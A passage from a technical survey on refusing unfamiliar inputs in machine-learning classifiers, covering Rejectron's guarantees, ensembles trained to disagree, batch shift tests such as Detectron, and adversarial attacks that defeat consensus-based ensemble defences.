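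In the interval example, let $h$ be the interval from 0.3 to 0.6 and let $\varepsilon$ be 5%. Suppose 40 of 100 test inputs are at 0.7 and the rest lie where all fitting intervals agree. The interval from 0.3 to 0.7 fits the training data and disagrees with $h$ on those 40, so Rejectron refuses inputs above 0.6 and up to 0.7. If only three test inputs are at 0.7, Rejectron stops at once and answers "negative" for all three, which risks three errors. The version-space rule would refuse them. Both methods answer "negative" at 50, however many test inputs are there, because no fitting interval contains 50.

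The limit on errors follows from the search. The true classifier fits the training data, so it is one of the candidates in step 2. If Rejectron accepted and $h$ misclassified more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the test inputs, the true classifier would score above $\varepsilon$ and the algorithm would not have stopped.

Wrongful refusals are limited for a different reason. Every candidate that causes a refusal agrees with $h$ on all the training examples, so Rejectron never refuses a training example. It also runs for at most $1/\varepsilon$ rounds, because each round removes more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the test inputs, and this keeps the refused region fairly simple. A simple region that contains none of a large set of training examples is unlikely to contain many new inputs from the same source.

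### What the bounds promise

The bounds depend on the class's VC dimension $d$, the largest number of inputs that its candidates can label in every possible way. For intervals $d = 2$, since no interval can include the outer two of three numbers and exclude the middle one. Let $P$ be the source of the training examples and $Q$ the source of the test inputs. With probability at least $1-\delta$, Rejectron gives wrong answers on at most $2\varepsilon^*$ of inputs from $Q$ and refuses at most $\varepsilon^*$ of inputs from $P$, where

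$$\varepsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{8d\ln 2n}{n}} + \frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}.$$

For intervals with $\delta = 0.05$ and 10,000 examples of each kind, this limits errors to 26% and refusals to 13%. With a million of each, the limits are 3.1% and 1.5%. The error limits are shares of all inputs from $Q$, including refused ones, so the error rate among answered inputs (the selective error) can be higher.

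Another theorem covers an adversary who knows the training data, the classifier and the algorithm, and may replace any of the ordinary test inputs. It limits the errors on the altered batch and the refusals among the original inputs. For intervals with 10,000 examples of each kind, both limits are 7.6%.

If $Q$ has nothing in common with $P$, refusing everything may be the only safe choice, so no method can promise few refusals on $Q$. The guarantee therefore limits refusals on $P$, even though the system has to work on $Q$. Without any limit, a system that always abstains would satisfy the guarantee, as *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) points out. The limit on $P$ also restricts refusals on $Q$ to the extent that the two overlap. For example, if a system refuses 2% of an ordinary batch and an adversary replaces 30% of the inputs, it refuses at most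 32% of the altered batch.

These results do not contradict the impossibility theorems of Fang and colleagues. Rejectron uses unlabelled test inputs, which those theorems assume are unavailable. It also answers an unfamiliar input whenever the training data and the chosen class of rules together determine the label, so it does not try to identify every unfamiliar input.

### What happens when an assumption fails

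The guarantees require the true classifier to belong to the class. Goldwasser and colleagues also studied the case in which the best candidate is wrong on up to a share $\eta$ of inputs from each source. They proved that no method can then guarantee that the error rate on test inputs and the refusal rate on training-like inputs are both below $\sqrt{\eta/8}$. Reducing $\eta$ from 8% to 2% only lowers this limit from 10% to 5%. A modified Rejectron comes close to the limit.

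The correct label of an input must also stay the same between training and use. If a new law changes which images are illegal, all the candidates that fit data labeled under the old law can agree on a wrong answer. The theory also assumes that every input's correct label is among the known ones, so the guarantee of few errors does not cover a photograph of a tennis ball shown to the fruit classifiers. Rejectron might refuse the photograph if fitting candidates disagree about many such images, but not if they all label tennis balls as apples.

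The batch of test inputs must also be large. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for some classes and a suitable adversary, keeping errors and refusals below $\varepsilon$ requires on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ training examples and as many test inputs. Ordinary noise-free learning, where training and test inputs come from the same source, needs only about $d/\varepsilon$ training examples. Cutting $\varepsilon$ to a tenth therefore takes about a hundred times as many examples, compared with ten times as many in ordinary learning. An application that must answer each input immediately cannot wait for a batch, but its operator could run the check daily and review earlier answers.

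### An experiment with handwritten letters

Goldwasser and colleagues tested a related algorithm, URejectron, which ignores the training labels. It looks for two candidate classifiers that agree with each other on the training inputs but disagree on many test inputs, and refuses the inputs on which they disagree. It works with any number of classes, but it needs a more powerful search and may refuse inputs unnecessarily.

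The training set contained 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters. Each of two test sets contained 24,000 more lower-case letters and 24,000 unusual images. In one, the unusual images were capitals. In the other, an adversary took one misread image of each letter and made 3,000 near-copies, each with a single pixel changed by at most 4 of 256 brightness levels.

The experiment used a simplified, one-round URejectron that trained one classifier to tell training images from test images, rather than searching for two candidates. It refused to classify the images that this classifier scored as most likely to be test images. With a suitable threshold, it made few errors on the test images it answered and refused few ordinary letters.

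They compared it with SelectiveNet, a neural network trained with a built-in option to abstain but without access to the test images. SelectiveNet had an error rate of 0.8% on the test with capitals and 76.8% on the adversarial test. The second figure is probably for the altered images alone, since SelectiveNet made almost no errors on ordinary letters, which were half of the test set. In either case, SelectiveNet had no way to prevent the same mistake from recurring thousands of times.

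The adversarial test suited URejectron because thousands of nearly identical images are easy to distinguish from a varied training set. The simplified method lacks the full algorithm's guarantees. Capital letters were counted in the same classes as their lower-case forms, so every image had a correct answer and the experiment did not test unknown classes.

### Faster algorithms and their limits

Rejectron's search relies on a method for finding the candidate with the fewest errors on any set of labelled examples, and for many simple classes no efficient method is known. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, therefore looked for an algorithm with a weaker requirement.

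Training a classifier from the same class to tell test inputs from training inputs, much as in the letters experiment, does not always work. Kalai and Kanade give a small counterexample. The training inputs are two opposite points on a circle, the test inputs are those two and another opposite pair, and the candidate classifiers are straight lines through the centre. Such a line always puts opposite points on different sides, so it cannot separate the new pair from the old one.

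Kalai and Kanade's algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, first divides the inputs by the label that $h$ gives them, then separates test from training inputs within each part. There, a line can separate the one new point from the one old point. The algorithm needs only a learner that tolerates noise in one direction, and Kalai and Kanade proved that no weaker kind of learner would be enough. Even so, an efficient version for rules as simple as "A and B and C" would solve the long-standing problem of learning rules such as "A and B, or C and D".

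In a second paper, *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021), Kalai and Kanade gave each refusal a fixed penalty, as Chow had done. The loss then exceeds the usual bound by at most the penalty times the distance between the training and test distributions. If the penalty is 0.1 and an adversary replaces 30% of the inputs, the excess is at most 0.03.

Researchers later found efficient algorithms for training inputs that follow a known, regular distribution, such as a bell curve. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) greatly reduced the computation for several classes of rules. Its algorithm repeatedly searches the inputs that $h$ labels the same way for a region where test inputs are much more common than training inputs, and refuses everything in that region. For rules like "A and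 B, or C and D" of size $s$ on $d$ yes-or-no measurements, the running time falls from about $d^{\sqrt{s}}$ to about $d^{\log^2 s}$.

Without such knowledge of the training inputs, the problem remains hard even for linear classifiers. In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved that accepting or rejecting a whole test set is no easier than judging each input, because any efficient method for whole test sets can be converted into an efficient one for single inputs. They also overcame the difficulty for linear classifiers by letting the learner request labels for inputs of its choice before it sees the test set.

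Other work relaxes the need for a fixed batch. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) considers inputs that arrive one at a time, some inserted by an adversary, and penalises a refusal only if the input was genuine. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) applies Rejectron to each step of a task that a system learned by imitating an expert, and halts the system at the first step Rejectron refuses.

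### Why five agreeing networks carry no such guarantee

Suppose a designer checks only five of the intervals that fit the data, choosing each end at random from its permitted range. On average, the five agree on a third of the inputs in the two gaps where the full version space is divided. If inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, coverage rises from 50% to 67%. But if the true interval is drawn the same way, one in seven of the additional answers is wrong, and the selective error rises from zero to 3.6%. With 100 random intervals, only 2% of inputs in the gaps get an answer, and about 1% of those answers are wrong.

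Khani and colleagues needed only two mappings because their outputs were exact numbers, which two random mappings almost never share by accident. Class labels have far fewer possible values, so accidental agreement is more likely. At 0.85, five out of six intervals that fit the training data give the label "negative", so five random ones are unanimous 40% of the time even though the data don't determine the label.

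Five trained networks are a worse sample of the functions that fit the data than five random intervals, because their shared training method favours some of those functions over others. The networks may therefore agree on an input that many other fitting networks would label differently. Under El-Yaniv and Wiener's theorem, their answers have no guarantee on inputs where functions in the version space disagree.

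Polling every network that fits the training data would not help much either. A large network can usually learn its training photographs plus one more photograph under either label. The networks that fit would therefore disagree on nearly every new photograph, as the unions of two intervals did on nearly every number, and the system would refuse almost everything. Rejectron offers a compromise that researchers have since adapted to neural networks. One of the five members is trained to disagree wherever the training data allow it, instead of all five being trained alike in the hope that they differ.

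## Building ensembles whose members disagree on unfamiliar inputs

Ordinary training does not encourage the members of an ensemble to disagree on unfamiliar inputs. Researchers have tried to create that disagreement by combining many weak networks, by giving each member something different to learn, and by training members to disagree on data collected during deployment. The last method provides the best evidence that disagreement itself can detect unknown classes. But most versions of it need a batch of unlabelled inputs from deployment, and forcing members to disagree on familiar inputs can make the ensemble less accurate.

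### A herd of weak models

In *Herds of Dumb Models*, a paper for the SAFECOMP 2024 conference on computer safety, Mc Guire, Allende and Hernández compare an ensemble with a jury. Jurors have no special expertise, but their agreement carries weight if they are unbiased and judge independently. The paper therefore proposes using many untuned networks. A program picks each network's layers and training settings at random and trains it on a small random part of the data. At run time, each network receives a slightly different copy of the input, and the system replies "I don't know" unless the networks agree.

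For a first test, Mc Guire and colleagues trained 234 networks, each on 20% of CIFAR-10. The networks averaged 80% accuracy. They drew 128 networks and divided them into eight herds of 16. Each herd returned a class or "I don't know", and the system answered only if all eight herds returned the same class.

On 300 familiar photographs, a single herd answered about 179 on average and got 3 of those wrong. The eight herds together answered 134 (45% coverage), all correctly. On 300 photographs from CIFAR-100, whose classes have different names, a single herd accepted about 43 and the eight together accepted 15. Mc Guire and colleagues inspected the 15 and counted only four as real errors, because CIFAR-100 contains vehicles that fit the CIFAR-10 classes for cars and trucks.

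The sample is small, so 134 correct answers out of 134 are compatible with a true error rate of about 2%. The herds were also far from independent. If each accepted 14% of the unfamiliar photographs independently, all eight would accept a given photograph with a probability of less than one in a million. Mc Guire and colleagues attribute wrong agreements to coincidence, but a common cause, such as a resemblance that all the herds respond to, is much more likely.

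The test did not compare the system with an ordinary ensemble or with a single network using a stricter threshold. Any detector allowed to reject 55% of familiar photographs can catch many unfamiliar ones just by rejecting often, so the result doesn't show that weak, varied networks help. The jury theorem doesn't show this either, since it does not cover unknown classes. The statistical assurance promised for safety-critical systems is also still a proposal, with no supporting calculation. Mc Guire and colleagues acknowledge that their system still rejects too many inputs.

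### Members that learn different things

Members could also differ in what they learn to predict. Shalev, Adi and Keshet (2018), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Multiple Semantic Label Representations*, replaced class labels with word embeddings, lists of numbers that place words with similar meanings close together. They took five sets of embeddings, built from different texts or by different methods, so that "truck" had five different representations. One network with five output branches learned to reproduce all of them by minimising

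$$\sum_{k=1}^{5} \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1 - \cos\big(e^k(y),\, f^k(x)\big)\Big),$$

where $f^k(x)$ is the output of branch $k$ and $e^k(y)$ is the corresponding embedding of the correct label. The network returns the label closest to all five outputs. To detect unfamiliar inputs, Shalev and colleagues did not use disagreement. They added up the squared lengths of the five output vectors and flagged an input if the total was low.

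The table compares the FPR@95 of this method with that of an ordinary ensemble and of a version that used only one set of embeddings.

| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Ordinary ensemble | One set of embeddings | Five sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 spoken words | 7 other words | 72.7% | 70.6% | 69.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 6.0% | 2.4% | 4.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Rooms and buildings | 46.2% | 26.1% | 23.0% |
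| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 56.1% | 48.7% | 45.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 85.9% | 75.8% | 60.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 73.6% | 80.8% | 77.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Rooms and buildings | 79.5% | 81.0% | 80.9% |

Five sets of embeddings beat the ordinary ensemble in five of the seven comparisons. Shalev and colleagues attribute the two losses to overlapping classes. For example, photographs of bedrooms often contain a bed, which is a CIFAR-100 class. But a single set of embeddings beat the ensemble in the same five comparisons, so much of the improvement must come from the new kind of label and the new score rather than from variety among the branches. The method was less accurate than the ensemble at classifying CIFAR-100 (78.2% against 81.4%).

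The unanimity rule, which refuses every image on which the five predictions differ, was tested only on adversarial images made by attacking a separate network. The ensemble with different label representations caught 62.0% of the altered images and refused 15.2% of unaltered ones, compared with 43.9% and 11.7% for five ordinary networks. When both systems were set to refuse 3% of unaltered images, they caught 28.6% and 15.4% of the altered ones, respectively. Different label representations made disagreement more informative in this test, but most altered images still passed at the 3% setting.

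Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection via Deep Multi-Comprehension Ensemble*, trained each ensemble member on a different task. One learned ordinary classification, another learned to place photographs of the same class close together in feature space, and a third learned to match altered copies of the same photograph without using labels. The mixed ensemble scored 0.13, compared with 0.87 for three ordinary classifiers, on an index of how well a linear transformation turns one network's features into another's, where 1 means a perfect match.

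The members do not vote. Xu and colleagues average their features and measure how far the result lies from the nearest training examples. If the features of $M$ members have a correlation of $\rho$, averaging multiplies their variance by

$$\frac{1 + (M-1)\rho}{M}.$$

Averaging three members leaves 93% of a single member's variance when their correlation is 0.9, and 40% when it is 0.1. Diversity therefore helps by cancelling noise, much as Xia and Bouganis argued for ordinary ensembles, even when the members agree on the class.

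The next table gives the FPR@95. The first column of results is an average over five sets of images unlike CIFAR-10, and the last is an average over four sets unlike ImageNet.

| Networks | CIFAR-10 against five other sets | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | ImageNet against four other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 30.8% | 56.8% | 54.0% |
| Three classifiers | 27.8% | 53.4% | 46.4% |
| One network trained to group classes | 11.1% | 37.4% | 38.5% |
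| Three networks trained to group classes | 10.3% | 36.7% | 35.7% |
| One network for each of three tasks | 5.6% | 23.4% | 30.7% |

Comparing the mixed-task ensemble's FPR@95 of 5.6% with an ordinary ensemble's 27.8% overstates the value of variety, because a single network trained to group classes already reached 11.1%. Compared with three such networks, which is a fairer baseline, mixing the tasks still cut FPR@95 by nearly half on the first test and by about a third on CIFAR-100, but by only five percentage points on ImageNet.

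Varying the training data worked badly. Three classifiers that each learned from a random 80% of CIFAR-10 accepted 50.9% of the unfamiliar images, almost twice as many as three trained on all of it. Xu and colleagues suggest that with less training data, each network learns the familiar classes less well. The herd may have the same problem, since its networks learned from only 20% each.

### Training members to contradict each other

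*Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement* (Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang, 2020) describes a method meant to make ensemble members disagree only on the unknown class. In its example, a hospital classifies X-rays automatically and, at the end of each week, searches that week's images for a new disease. The images have no labels, and most show known conditions. The method uses this unlabelled batch as training data.

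Each member starts as a copy of the existing classifier. The designer picks a different class for each member, gives that label to every image in the batch, and continues training on the batch together with the correctly labelled original data. Suppose a digit reader's batch contains digits and the letter K. One member trains with the whole batch labelled 3, and another with it labelled 7. Both labels are wrong for a 5 in the batch, and thousands of correctly labelled 5s in the original data contradict them. Nothing in that data contradicts either label for a K, so the first member quickly learns to call it a 3 and the second learns to call it a 7.

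Networks tend to fit such contradictory labels late in training. Țifrea and colleagues therefore stop training when accuracy on separate, correctly labelled validation images is highest. They proved that a suitable stopping time exists for a simplified network and data set. Training for longer makes the members misclassify ordinary digits, so they disagree on familiar images too.

The suspicion score is the average distance between the members' class probabilities,

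$$\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j} \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{c} \big|p_i(c) - p_j(c)\big|,$$

where $K$ is the number of members. It is 0 if all members give the same probabilities, and 1 if every pair is certain of different classes.

In their hardest tests, they treated half of a data set's classes as unknown. The table gives AUROCs for three trained members, an ordinary ensemble of five, and one network trained to tell the batch from the original data.

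| Familiar and unknown classes | Ordinary ensemble | Batch against original data | Trained disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| House-number digits 0–4 and 5–9 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Two halves of CIFAR-10 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Two halves of CIFAR-100 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.81 |

The middle column is the more useful comparison because the ordinary ensemble never saw the batch. The method in that column did, but training for disagreement made better use of it. On a set of medical-image tests, training for disagreement reached a mean AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.85 for the best other method.

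At a threshold that caught 95% of images from the unknown half of CIFAR-10, the method still refused 43% of images from the familiar half, compared with 61% for an ordinary ensemble. Half of each unlabelled batch came from the unknown classes, a far higher proportion than most hospitals would see in a week. Țifrea and colleagues report good results over a broad range of proportions, but say that the method doesn't suit immediate decisions or very rare outliers. A single tennis ball among a week's fruit photographs would probably affect training too little to be detected.

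Other recent methods use unlabelled deployment data without an ensemble. *Medix* (2025) trains a separate detector on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant-disease classifiers, calls this the most realistic data assumption among the methods it compares, and notes that the share of unfamiliar inputs in the mixture affects performance.

### Judging a batch instead of one input

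The trained members in the hospital example learn from a batch but then score each X-ray separately. A hospital might instead ask whether this month's patients as a group differ so much from the training data that it should stop using the classifier. Weak evidence about each input can be enough to answer that. Suppose a pair of classifiers disagrees on 20% of familiar inputs and 30% of shifted ones. Disagreement then has an AUROC of only 0.55 as a score for single inputs. But in a batch of 1,000, 300 disagreements would be about eight standard deviations above the 200 expected from familiar inputs. A batch test can't replace refusing individual inputs, because one strange input hardly changes the count.

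Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, turned the Rejectron idea, searching for a classifier that fits the old data but disagrees on the new, into a batch test called Detectron. Given a classifier $f$ in use, labelled training data $P$ and an unlabelled batch $Q$, they train a new classifier $g$ to minimise

$$\frac{1}{|P|+|Q|}\left(\sum_{(x,y)\in P} \ell\big(g(x), y\big) + \lambda \sum_{x\in Q} \tilde\ell\big(g(x), f(x)\big)\right).$$

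Here $\ell$ is the usual penalty for a wrong label, and $\tilde\ell$ is lowest when $g$ spreads its probability evenly over every class except the one $f$ returned. With $N$ classes,

$$\tilde\ell\big(g(x), f(x)\big) = -\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{c \neq f(x)} \log g_c(x).$$

They set $\lambda = 1/(|Q|+1)$, which is meant to give the training examples the same priority as Rejectron's many copies of them did.

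Detectron then trains further classifiers, up to five in all, each on the inputs where no earlier one disagreed with $f$. It measures the share of the batch on which at least one of them disagrees with $f$. A flexible network can also learn to disagree on some familiar inputs, so Ginsberg and colleagues repeat the procedure on batches of held-out familiar inputs. They raise an alarm only if the share for the new batch is higher than for 95% of those batches. They also tried a second version that compares the entropy of the averaged predictions.

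The tests covered three kinds of shift: newly collected photographs of the CIFAR-10 classes, tissue slides from other hospitals, and heart patients' records from other hospitals. The table gives the percentage of shifted batches detected at a false-alarm rate of 5%, for batches of 10 and 50 inputs.

| Method | Photographs, 10 / 50 | Tissue slides, 10 / 50 | Heart records, 10 / 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
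| Ordinary ensemble, disagreement | 23 / 74 | 10 / 13 | 2 / 32 |
| Ordinary ensemble, entropy | 33 / 68 | 14 / 82 | 13 / 64 |
| Detectron, disagreement | 37 / 83 | 97 / 96 | 24 / 82 |
| Detectron, entropy | 35 / 92 | 97 / 100 | 45 / 100 |

The benefit of training members to disagree is clearest on the tissue slides. Ordinary members hardly disagreed more on slides from another hospital than on familiar ones, while members trained to disagree revealed the change from ten slides. The comparison on heart records is harder to interpret because Detectron used decision trees and the ordinary ensembles used small neural networks. All the inputs belonged to known classes, so none of these tests shows whether Detectron would detect a new disease. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a hospital that tests weekly would also get two or three false alarms a year.

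Detectron needs the original training data and a round of training for every batch. D3M, which Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, needs neither. It learns a probability distribution over the outputs of a network's last layer. For each batch, it draws many alternative sets of predictions and records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the network's usual answers. It raises an alarm if that rate is unusually high compared with the rates for batches of familiar data.

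With 50 inputs, D3M detected 74% of the shifted photograph batches, 99% of the tissue batches and 69% of the heart-record batches. Nguyen and colleagues list Detectron's 2022 results beside these, but the comparison favours D3M because its false-alarm rate was up to 10%, while Detectron's was 5%. D3M's results also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points on the heart records. The alternative predictions mostly agreed, so Nguyen and colleagues drew each label at random from the predicted probabilities. Some of the measured disagreement is therefore just the network's own uncertainty.

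### Disagreement without data from use

More recent methods do not need a batch because they train members to disagree on data the designer already has. Rubinstein and Scimeca (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, use hard training examples, which lets the method work on a dataset as large as ImageNet.

*Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* trains an ensemble to disagree on blurred copies of its training images. The ensemble has three networks, each with five small classifiers attached. The classifiers learn the correct labels on clean satellite images, and training minimises the usual classification penalty minus 0.3 times their disagreement $D$ on the blurred copies. The researchers chose blur because, of the alterations they tried, it made ordinary networks most uncertain while leaving the rough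 layout of a scene visible.

This ensemble had an FPR@95 of 14.8% on one set of unfamiliar aerial photographs when the score was the top-class probability of the averaged prediction. The FPR@95 was 23.7% for five ordinary networks and 22.3% for the same design without the disagreement term. Accuracy on familiar images was 98.3%, against 98.4% for the five ordinary networks. With disagreement as the score, the ensemble's FPR@95 was 25.8%, worse than the ordinary ensemble's 22.4%, though its AUROC was slightly better. Training for disagreement therefore helped more when the score came from the averaged prediction than when it came from disagreement alone. With a different network design, the FPR@95 fell only from 33.6% to 32.0%.

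*Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) penalises correlation between ensemble members that share most of a network. This raised AUROC from 0.888 to 0.944 on unfamiliar inputs close to the familiar data, without lowering accuracy.

### What forced disagreement costs

Encouraging members to differ during training can reduce the ensemble's accuracy. In *The Best Deep Ensembles Sacrifice Predictive Diversity* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022), it almost always produced a worse ensemble. As with the Brier score, the ensemble's loss equals the members' average loss minus a measure of their diversity. If the average loss is 0.30 and diversity is 0.05, the ensemble's loss is 0.25. Training that doubles diversity to 0.10 but raises the average loss to 0.38 increases the ensemble's loss to 0.28.

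Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) followed this up in a study of 574 ensembles, *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*. Encouraging diversity improved 73% of the ensembles of small networks, but harmed 61% of those made of large networks and made no significant difference to another 29%. On ImageNet, the strongest diversity setting reduced the accuracy of an ensemble of three ResNet-18 networks from 71.5% to 70.2%.

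Large networks suffer more because most of their predictions are already confident and correct. If three members each give the right class a probability of 0.99, they can differ noticeably only if at least one assigns that class a lower probability. Small networks make more errors, which can cancel out when they differ. This lends some support to ensembles of weak models, but in a further comparison of more than 1,000 ensembles, the most accurate were built from stronger, more similar networks.

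These experiments encouraged disagreement on familiar training data and measured accuracy, so they do not rule out better detection of unknown classes. But they explain why Țifrea and colleagues stop training early, and why the satellite classifiers are trained to disagree only on blurred images. Abe and colleagues also found that an ordinary ensemble would have correctly classified most of the test photographs that forced diversity affected most. A consensus rule would turn many of those correct answers into abstentions.

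## Attacks that make every member give the same wrong answer

An attacker who knows how an ensemble works can often find a small change to an image that makes every member return the same wrong class. A consensus rule then accepts the image. Several ensembles that refused many altered images in their designers' tests failed against attacks tailored to those ensembles.

### Why an attack on one network often works on another

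Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning an image altered to fool one network also fools others the attacker never examined. In *Toward Adversarial Robustness by Diversity in an Ensemble*, Abbasi, Rajabi and colleagues (2020) altered handwritten digits to fool one network, then tested them on another with the same design but different random starting values. The second network could refuse to classify a digit if its confidence was low. With one standard attack, it gave wrong answers to 88.7% of the altered digits. An ensemble of five such networks, which could also refuse, gave wrong answers to 72.7%.

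One attack can fool several networks partly because their gradients are similar. A network's gradient for an image is the direction of change that increases its error fastest, so when two networks have similar gradients, a change that raises one network's error also raises the other's. Designers have therefore tried to make ensemble members less alike. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (2019) trained members to have gradients that point in different directions, which made the ensemble more accurate on images altered without access to its members. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019) instead encouraged members to differ in the probabilities they give to classes other than the most likely one. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) explains that an attacker who cannot inspect a system may build a substitute and rely on images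 that fool the substitute to fool the system too. Reducing this transfer should make such attacks less effective.

An attacker who can inspect the members doesn't need transfer, because they can look for one change that works on all of them. Suppose $M$ members have gradients of equal length, and the cosine of the angle between any two gradients is $\rho$. For small changes, the change needed to raise every member's error by a given amount is

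$$\sqrt{\frac{M}{1+(M-1)\rho}}$$

times as large as the change needed for one member. If the gradients are perpendicular ($\rho = 0$), fooling five members takes a change 2.2 times as large. If $\rho = 0.25$, it takes 1.6 times, and no number of members raises this above 2. Real networks follow this formula only approximately, but it shows why extra members can make an attack more expensive without preventing it. Requiring unanimity doesn't help much, since the attacker is already trying to fool every member.

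*Promoting Ensemble Diversity* raised accuracy under one common attack from 37.4% to 44.2%. The paper acknowledges that larger changes to the images still defeat the ensemble, and proposes using the same kind of diversity as a score for detecting altered images. Training encourages this diversity on ordinary images, so it is a different signal from disagreement about the class. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented this ensemble and twelve other published defences. Almost all the designers had already tried adaptive attacks, but those attacks were too weak or poorly matched to the defence.

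### Specialists that must all agree

Abbasi and Gagné (2017), in *Robustness to Adversarial Examples through an Ensemble of Specialists*, noticed that altered images of a given class tend to be mistaken for the same few other classes. For each of ten classes, they trained one specialist network on those few classes and another on the remaining ones. The ensemble has 21 members, including a generalist trained on all ten classes, and each class has 11 members that can recognise it. They hoped that no single alteration would mislead all the relevant specialists.

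If all 11 networks that can recognise a class vote for it, the ensemble averages their probabilities. Otherwise, it averages the probabilities of all 21 networks. At most ten of these voted for the leading class, so if the others give it almost no probability, its average is at most about 10/21, or 0.48. The system refuses any image whose highest average probability is below 0.5, so in practice it answers only when every network that can recognise the class votes for it.

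Abbasi and Gagné reported that most of the altered images misclassified by the ensemble fell below this threshold. The attacks were made against a separate network, so the experiment tested whether they transfer to the ensemble. The 2020 follow-up by Abbasi and colleagues gives figures for a similar ensemble. The table shows the percentage of altered digits that received a wrong answer instead of a correct one or a refusal.

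| Attack on a separate network | One network | Five ordinary networks | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 48.2% | 24.0% | 18.6% |
| Targeted fast gradient sign | 28.2% | 18.4% | 18.1% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 41.5% | 28.5% | 24.0% |
| DeepFool | 88.7% | 72.7% | 54.2% |

The specialists did best in every row, though their advantage over five ordinary networks was sometimes tiny. On CIFAR-10 photographs altered with the fast gradient sign attack, their rate of wrong answers was 25.7%, compared with 36.6% for five ordinary networks. But they wrongly refused or misclassified 21.3% of the unaltered photographs, compared with 12.1% for a single network.

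Abbasi and colleagues also attacked the specialist ensemble directly. It gave a confident wrong answer for 14% to 45% of the altered digits, depending on the attack, compared with 49% to 72% for five ordinary networks. These attacks took at most ten steps, so they were probably not the strongest possible. In a harder test, the researchers used the Carlini–Wagner attack on a second specialist ensemble and showed the resulting 100 digits to the first, which refused 74. Some of the other 26 were distorted enough to mislead a person, so they arguably no longer counted as adversarial examples.

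### Members trained to disagree on noisy images

Bagnall, Bunescu and Stewart (2017), in *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples*, took a more direct approach, much like the later satellite-image ensemble that learned to disagree on blurred photographs. They trained five networks to classify ordinary images correctly while disagreeing on copies with random noise. For $N$ members, training minimises

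$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} \log p_n(y \mid x) \;+\; \lambda\,\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{n<m}\sum_c p_n(c \mid \tilde x)\,p_m(c \mid \tilde x),$$

where $x$ is the original image, $y$ its correct class and $\tilde x$ the noisy copy. The second term is large when two members give high probabilities to the same class. The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly training discourages this.

The refusal rule uses each member's full ranking of the classes. A member's first choice gets 0 points, its second choice 1 point, and so on. The ensemble adds up the points for each class and refuses the image if the lowest total exceeds a threshold, which was 2 for digits and 5 for CIFAR-10. If three members rank "cat" first and two rank it second, its total is 2 and the ensemble accepts the image under either threshold. The CIFAR-10 threshold is so loose that the ensemble can answer even when its five members have five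 different first choices. If they all rank "cat" second, its total is 5 and the ensemble still answers "cat".

The table shows how the ensemble performed against an attacker who could inspect every member but tried only to cause errors, not to increase agreement. The percentages of wrong answers follow from the reported refusal rates and accuracy on accepted images.

| Attack | Digits refused | Digits answered wrongly | CIFAR-10 images refused | CIFAR-10 images answered wrongly |
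|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 99.8% | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| Basic iterative | 99.7% | 0.3% | 48.8% | 50% |
| DeepFool | 45.0% | 14% | 42.6% | 35% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 97.7% | 0.1% | 68.1% | 30% |

The ensemble stopped the fast gradient sign attack, which changes the image in a single step, but the other attacks caused many undetected errors on CIFAR-10. It also rejected 0.9% of unaltered digits and 4.6% of unaltered photographs. With mild random noise added, it rejected 30% of the digits and 39% of the photographs, although it would have classified most of them correctly.

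An attack can also make the members agree without being designed to do so. Bagnall and colleagues tried a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack designed to cause very confident errors, without accounting for the defence. It reduced accuracy to 9.6%, and the ensemble refused only 7.0% of the images. The researchers considered the distortion very high, but the result shows that members trained to disagree on random noise can still agree on a deliberately altered image.

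Finally, they adapted the basic iterative attack to increase agreement as well as error. Compared with the original attack, the refusal rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 48.8% to 27.1%, while accuracy rose from 8.0% to 26.4%. They describe the adapted attack as more successful, but about 49% of the images received a wrong answer, almost the same as the 50% from the original attack.

### Three combined defences and the attacks that defeated them

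*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) examines whether combining several weak defences can produce a strong one. It covers three combinations and presents an attack designed for each.

Feature squeezing runs one classifier on three versions of an image: the original, one with fewer colours or shades of grey, and one with neighbouring pixels smoothed together. It flags the image if any two of the three predictions differ too much. In the designers' tests with attackers who didn't know about the defence, it distinguished ordinary digits from altered ones with up to 99.7% accuracy.

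The second defence was Abbasi and Gagné's specialist ensemble. For the third, He and colleagues combined three detectors that other researchers had developed separately, and refused an image if any of them flagged it.

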